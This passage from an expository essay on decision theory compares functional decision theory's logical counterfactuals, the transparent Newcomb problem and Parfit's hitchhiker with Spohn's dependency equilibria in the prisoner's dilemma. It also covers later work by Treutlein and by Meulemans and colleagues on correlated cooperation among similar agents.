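A drawback of this wider notion of dependence is that FDT agents must consider logically impossible suppositions. What a function outputs for a given input is a matter of logic. If an agent's function in fact outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Yudkowsky points out that an agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't yet know which of her suppositions is impossible. That makes it easier to understand how she can entertain them, but it doesn't determine what else would be true if they held.

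Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider letting the agent suppose instead that she uses a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, so she would have to suppose that the predictor responds as if that function had behaved differently. This brings back the impossible supposition.

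Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for logical ones. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein had already identified these "logical counterfactuals" as a research topic in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are, since a twin or a predictor may run only an approximation of the agent's own.

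Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, recommended major revisions and published his criticisms after the journal rejected it. He makes several points about impossible suppositions:

- In mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then on the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, but it also contains a million and a round square.
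- An agent who supposes a false output while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce provides a foundation for FDT, but the theorem requires coherence.
- If FDT's output for one problem were different, its outputs for other problems might be different too. Nothing in the theory determines which of them the agent should hold fixed.

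The FDT paper contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, which people do fairly well. This is a fair reply to the worry about round squares, since nobody reasons that way in practice. But it gives no rule, and in their examples Yudkowsky and Soares draw the decisive arrows by hand.

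Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something contingent, namely that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. Spohn's decision node is contingent in the same way, so he avoids all three objections but loses the link to the distant machine.

Schwarz doubts that the link is worth having. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make his life miserable but would rather be miserable than never have existed. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he has them and is miserable. An agent who follows CDT has no children and a better life. Spohn's theory would agree with CDT here, because a son's decision can't influence whether his father had him.

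One reader objected that the story requires an endless line of ancestors who all faced this choice. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father only probably decided the same way. That version is a serious problem for FDT, because the son already exists and gains nothing from the policy.

### When the agent can see the million

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. If she does see them full, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 and taking only the $1,000,000.

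An FDT agent sets her function's output for the input "full" without adding to her beliefs that the box is full. This output affects how likely she was to see a full box. If the output is one-boxing, she gets the million in the 99% of cases where the predictor is right. In the other 1%, she finds the box empty and takes both, for $1,000. If the output is two-boxing, the box is full only when the predictor makes a mistake.

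- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The paper misprints the first product in the second sum as "$110,00" instead of $10,010. Its formula for this case also wrongly conditions on observing a full box, which the general rule doesn't do. The calculation rightly ignores this condition, under which two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. A TDT agent who updated on the full box before setting her output would therefore take both boxes.

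Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, which specifies an act for every possible observation. The best policy here agrees with the sums above.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

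Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving $1,000 on the table in plain sight, which seems odd, by comparing it with *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once there, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying. They can foresee this, so they can't promise honestly, and the driver leaves them to die. Many people think the rescued agent should pay. But paying has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intuitions that treat the two cases differently deserve little trust. They add that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing given advance notice.

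Schwarz isn't persuaded. He argues that once the agent can see the million, how it got there has no bearing on what to do, and anyone who takes both boxes leaves $1,000 richer than someone who takes one. He concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, because they more often face a full box. But he prefers to judge theories by how well agents do in each situation, however they got there. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

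Spohn didn't apply his 2012 model to this problem, but its answer depends on when the agent decides. If she decides after seeing the full box, her decision causes only her act. Truncated reduction then adds no arrow to the prediction, so she should take both boxes.

If she decides before the prediction, she has to choose a plan for what to do if the box is full. This fits poorly with the model, where an act's only parent is a decision, because her act now also depends on what she sees. One way around this is to replace the act with the plan. The expected values are then the same as FDT's, and she should plan to take one box.

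However, this calculation holds only at the time of planning. In the original problem, an agent who decided early can repeat the calculation in front of the opaque box and still favour one-boxing, because she doesn't know what is inside. With transparent boxes, she can see what the predictor did, so the shadow arrow from her act to the prediction no longer supports one-boxing. The million is certain whichever act she considers, and a fresh calculation favours taking both boxes. To one-box, she has to carry out her earlier decision without reconsidering it, like the person who drinks the toxin at noon.

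An FDT agent gets the same answer however often she recalculates, even if she first hears of the game when she sees the full box. But each time she evaluates two-boxing, she has to imagine that the box in front of her is probably empty.

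## Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma: dependency equilibria and identical reasoners

Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side, so an argument for taking one box may also be an argument for cooperating. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who has nothing at stake in the agent's choice, both players in the dilemma have something to win, and each must act while guessing what the other will do.

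Ann and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect without learning the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, Ann's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, Ann and Bob each gain 1 by defecting. If both defect, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't help, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn considers this result "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality". He therefore tries to show that cooperation can be rational even in a single round.

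### From Nash equilibria to dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Players may choose at random, but independently, so one player's act carries no information about another's. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

Spohn drops the assumption of independence. He starts from a joint probability distribution *p* over pairs of acts and gives each act its conditional expected utility. For Ann's act *a*, with the sum running over Bob's acts *b*, this is:

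U(a) = Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b)

The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility of any act available to its player. The probabilities of Ann's acts represent Bob's beliefs about her rather than any randomizing by Ann, and Spohn thinks no other reading makes sense here.

The following distribution is an example.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
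|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.624 | 0.1 |
| Ann defects | 0.1 | 0.176 |

Ann cooperates with probability 0.724 and defects with probability 0.276, so her two acts are worth:

- Cooperating: (0.624 / 0.724) × 2 + (0.1 / 0.724) × 0 ≈ 1.72
- Defecting: (0.1 / 0.276) × 3 + (0.176 / 0.276) × 1 ≈ 1.72

Ann's two acts have the same expected utility, and the same calculation holds for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Bob cooperates with probability 0.86 if Ann does and 0.36 if she doesn't, a difference of 50 percentage points. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 whatever Bob does, and his cooperation raises it by 2. Her two acts are therefore equally good at that difference, and cooperating is better if and only if the difference is larger.

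The example belongs to a family with one member for each number *x* from 0 to 1, where *x* is the probability that a given player cooperates:

- Both cooperate: ½x(1 + x)
- Only Ann cooperates, or only Bob does: ½x(1 − x) each
- Both defect: ½(1 − x)(2 − x)

Each act is then worth 1 + *x*, where *x* ≈ 0.724 in the example. Spohn also finds a family of equilibria, most of them lopsided. At one extreme, joint cooperation, joint defection and defection by Ann alone each have a probability of one third, which gives expected payoffs of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

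Finding these distributions means solving quadratic equations. In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels (2022) use algebraic geometry to study the set of solutions, which they call the Spohn variety. The Nash equilibria are the points in this set where the players' acts are independent.

### Acts that have probability zero

If both players are certain to cooperate, Ann's defection has probability zero, and the formula for its value divides by zero. Spohn's official definition avoids this with a limit. A distribution *p* is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions approaches it such that:

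- every distribution in the sequence gives every pair of acts a positive probability, and
- in the limit, each act that has positive probability in *p* is worth at least as much as any alternative.

As *x* approaches 1, the distributions in the family above approach certain joint cooperation, and the value of each act approaches 2. As *x* approaches 0, the distributions approach certain joint defection, and the value of each act approaches 1. Both outcomes are therefore dependency equilibria.

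Other sequences make cooperation strictly better. Suppose both players defect together with a small probability *ε*, each defects alone with the much smaller probability *ε*², and otherwise both cooperate. If Ann defects, Bob has almost certainly defected too, so as *ε* shrinks, the value of defecting approaches 1 for her and the value of cooperating approaches 2.

But if the players' small chances of defecting are independent, Bob almost certainly cooperates even when Ann defects, and the expected value of her defecting approaches 3. The definition requires only that one suitable sequence exist, so meeting it shows that cooperation fits *some* coherent set of beliefs about what a defection would indicate, but not that the players have any reason to hold those beliefs.

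Robert Aumann's older *correlated equilibria* also allow the players' acts to depend on each other, but the only one in the prisoner's dilemma is joint defection. In Aumann's scheme, a mediator draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. If Ann is told to cooperate and considers disobeying, she keeps her beliefs about Bob fixed, so defecting still gains her 1.

### Can one player's decision influence the other's?

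Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. If Bob moves second and has seen Ann's move, his act depends on hers. But if her act also depends on his, that looks like a causal loop.

Spohn's later solution gives each player a decision node, as in his treatment of Newcomb's problem. A double arrow joins the two decisions, with no arrow between the acts. He avoids a loop by treating the decisions as extended in time, so that influence can pass back and forth while they form. The influence has to run both ways. If Ann only predicted and Bob only decided, she would defect whatever she predicted, because unlike Newcomb's predictor she has interests of her own.

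An obvious objection is that the prisoners sit in separate cells and so cannot influence each other's decisions. Spohn accepts that one *may* describe them this way, and that defection is then the only rational choice, but he denies that one has to. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, where he thinks the agent may regard her decision as made long ago. He argues that even without communication, the players should see their decisions as linked, because only then can each of them maximize conditional expected utility.

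This argument fails for players who have never had any contact. Ann can decide early, like the agent in the toxin puzzle, but she can't make Bob's decision respond to hers unless something about her decision reaches him through a conversation, her face or her past conduct. Ann would benefit from such a link, but that gives her no reason to believe that one exists.

A shared upbringing or training could make Ann and Bob decide alike without contact, but it would be a common cause of both decisions, as in Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem. By Spohn's own rules, Ann should then defect. Because the double arrow stands for influence in both directions, the probability of Bob's act given Ann's reflects his influence on her as well as hers on him. Only her influence on him gives her a causal reason to cooperate. For cooperation to be rational, each player's decision therefore has to raise the chance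 of the other's cooperation by more than 50 percentage points through its own effects, and a strong correlation between their acts does not guarantee that.

Players who know each other, or who meet repeatedly, could have such a link. Spohn points out that repetition makes each player's rationality easier to observe, and that a defection would lower the other player's expectation of future cooperation. If cooperation is rational in a single round, defection in the last round is also no longer certain, so the argument that reasons backward from it fails.

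Spohn is less sure of this account than of his account of Newcomb's problem. He connects his doubt with a doctrine he had long opposed, the economist John Harsanyi's view that the structure of a game can determine what rational players should believe about each other. His solution needs something similar, since Ann's belief that Bob's decision is linked to hers comes from the payoffs and the assumption that both are rational, not from separate evidence of influence.

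### Twins who share a function

Yudkowsky and Soares open their case for FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and know they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each.

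EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating. An FDT agent chooses one output for both players, so she only has to compare $1,000,000 with $1,000.

This resembles what philosophers call the mirror principle, that two people in the same decision situation will act alike. Ann can then compare joint cooperation with joint defection and choose the better. Spohn accepts the conclusion but calls the argument "much too quick". Two players who both defect also act alike, so the principle doesn't show that cooperation is rational. It is also hard to apply when the players' positions differ. The first objection doesn't apply to FDT, which has a rule for comparing the two joint outcomes. The second is harder to answer, because if Ann and Bob have different payoffs, the function receives different inputs, and someone has to work out how its output for Ann's situation bears on its output for Bob's.

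The two theories require Ann to know different things about Bob. For Spohn, she needs to know that Bob can tell what she has decided and responds to it, though he may reason quite differently from her. FDT doesn't require any such influence if she knows that he carries out her decision function on the same input. Knowing that he is clever, or that he has read the same books, isn't enough.

When the players are only partly alike, both theories use the same calculation. Let *c* be the probability that Bob's choice follows Ann's, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates with some fixed probability. If Ann cooperates rather than defects, the probability that Bob cooperates rises by *c*. With Spohn's payoffs, she should cooperate if *c* is above one half. In the twins' game, cooperating costs a player $1,000 and the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so any *c* above 0.1% is enough.

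For Spohn, *c* measures causal influence, which one could in principle test by changing Ann's mind and watching Bob. For FDT, it measures how likely Bob is to carry out the same function as Ann. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it, which is plausible for a calculator that occasionally malfunctions. But a high overall similarity between two people doesn't guarantee a high *c*, because they may agree on nearly every question and still differ on whether to cooperate with a twin.

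### Too many equilibria

Spohn proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and that so is any pair of pure strategies that both players like at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, each player believes that if she departed from the pair, the other would play his part in the Nash equilibrium. Departing would then get her at most her Nash payoff, so she has no reason to do it. Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, because both players prefer it to joint defection, the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

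The test is sufficient but not necessary. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each of the four outcomes can be certain in some dependency equilibrium, even though one player is then sure to lose. The losing player keeps her coin as it is because she believes that if she turned it over, her opponent would turn his over too.

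Spohn narrows the choice to dependency equilibria that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other dependency equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only joint cooperation. In matching pennies, it excludes nothing, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. It also leaves more than one equilibrium when a couple want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Spohn has nothing to say about how to choose among several such equilibria, except that bargaining theory may help.

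Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses bargaining theory for this purpose. The paper concerns the idea that a very large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If our choice to take their goals into account is evidence that they will take ours into account, everyone can gain, even though no communication is possible. Treutlein proposes the *Nash bargaining solution* as a compromise they might all settle on. It maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

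Treutlein shows that such a compromise can be an equilibrium by extending Spohn's result to any number of players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Each player has a *type*, which represents her values and circumstances. If every type expects to do at least as well under a plan as in an ordinary equilibrium with independent acts, the plan is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein also fills a gap in Spohn's proof by showing how to handle acts that have probability zero in the Nash equilibrium.

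A small example shows what the condition demands. There are two equally likely types. A cooperating player produces 2 units of value for every player of either type, including herself. A defecting player produces 3 for players of her own type and nothing for the other type. With two players, universal cooperation gives each of them 4 and universal defection gives 4.5 on average, because the other player may well be of the same type. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium then, even if all the players' choices match. With ten players, the totals are 20 and 16.5, and it can. (Treutlein's own figures for ten players, 22 and 18, are correct for eleven.)

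Treutlein also considers players who may not share a decision procedure. If some players act independently of the agent, the agent leaves their possible gains and losses out of her comparison. She gives each type less weight the less likely its members are to reason as she does. This doesn't require a new theory, but it can reduce the gains from trade if she thinks that people with other values are also less likely to reason like her.

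Treutlein's model uses Spohn's equilibrium but not his reason for accepting it, because the correlation between the players' acts has a different source. Treutlein notes that Spohn relies on earlier causal interaction, which agents in separate parts of the universe have never had, and suggests that their acts may instead depend on each other logically, much as in Yudkowsky's theory. The model also assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about how their acts are correlated. Treutlein considers this assumption too strong unless something, such as repeated play or mutual simulation, makes those beliefs agree.

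### Learning to expect a copy

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe how players might learn correlated beliefs. They study idealized AI agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that include itself, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

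One of their examples uses the prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs. Two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to influence later rounds. Each begins with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a range of possible policies. If the initial probability of a copy is 20%, both agents defect at first. But copies are certain to make the same moves, while independent players might not, so each round of joint defection raises the probability that the other is a copy. Once that probability passes one half, the same threshold as before, both agents cooperate from then on.

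This doesn't happen with every set of initial beliefs. Suppose the agents start with a 20% probability that they are facing a copy, and assign a probability of at least 25% to an independently drawn policy defecting forever. Then their probability of facing a copy never rises above one half, and they defect in every round.

Meulemans and colleagues call the outcome an *embedded equilibrium*, a concept they based partly on Spohn's. In the subjective version, each agent follows a policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games if the agents' initial beliefs give the truth positive probability and rule out no possible action. In the stricter version, the agents know each other's actual policies and share the same assumptions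 about what a departure from those policies would indicate.

They also prove that every dependency equilibrium of a one-shot game can take the form of a *correlated* embedded equilibrium. In their construction, a device draws a pair of acts from Spohn's joint distribution and privately recommends one to each player. Each player follows the recommendation because Spohn's conditional probabilities determine what she would expect if she deviated. The players don't need the device when both are certain to cooperate, but they do in mixed cases such as the one with probabilities 0.624, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.176, because independent choices can't produce that distribution.

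Meulemans and colleagues defend cooperation on evidential grounds and contrast this with Spohn's appeal to causal links between the players' decisions. In their model, neither agent's move affects the other's in the same round. Agents may be alike because they share an origin or because they separately found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent should take seriously from the start the hypothesis that the other agent is its copy, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

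This deals with the lack of contact that undermines Spohn's argument, but it won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who doesn't count such evidence as a reason to cooperate. The convergence proof can't settle that dispute because it describes how agents that already follow evidential reasoning will behave.

Meulemans and colleagues also describe a causal counterpart to their agents, which doesn't predict its own actions but suspects that its surroundings copy them. If the suspicion is strong enough, two such agents also learn to cooperate, each believing that its own move causes the other's. The paper calls this belief causally incorrect because the opponent is a separate agent who chooses at the same time. Spohn places the influence between decisions rather than acts, so his players can be right about it if they have had some contact beforehand. Without contact, they would be making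 a similar mistake.
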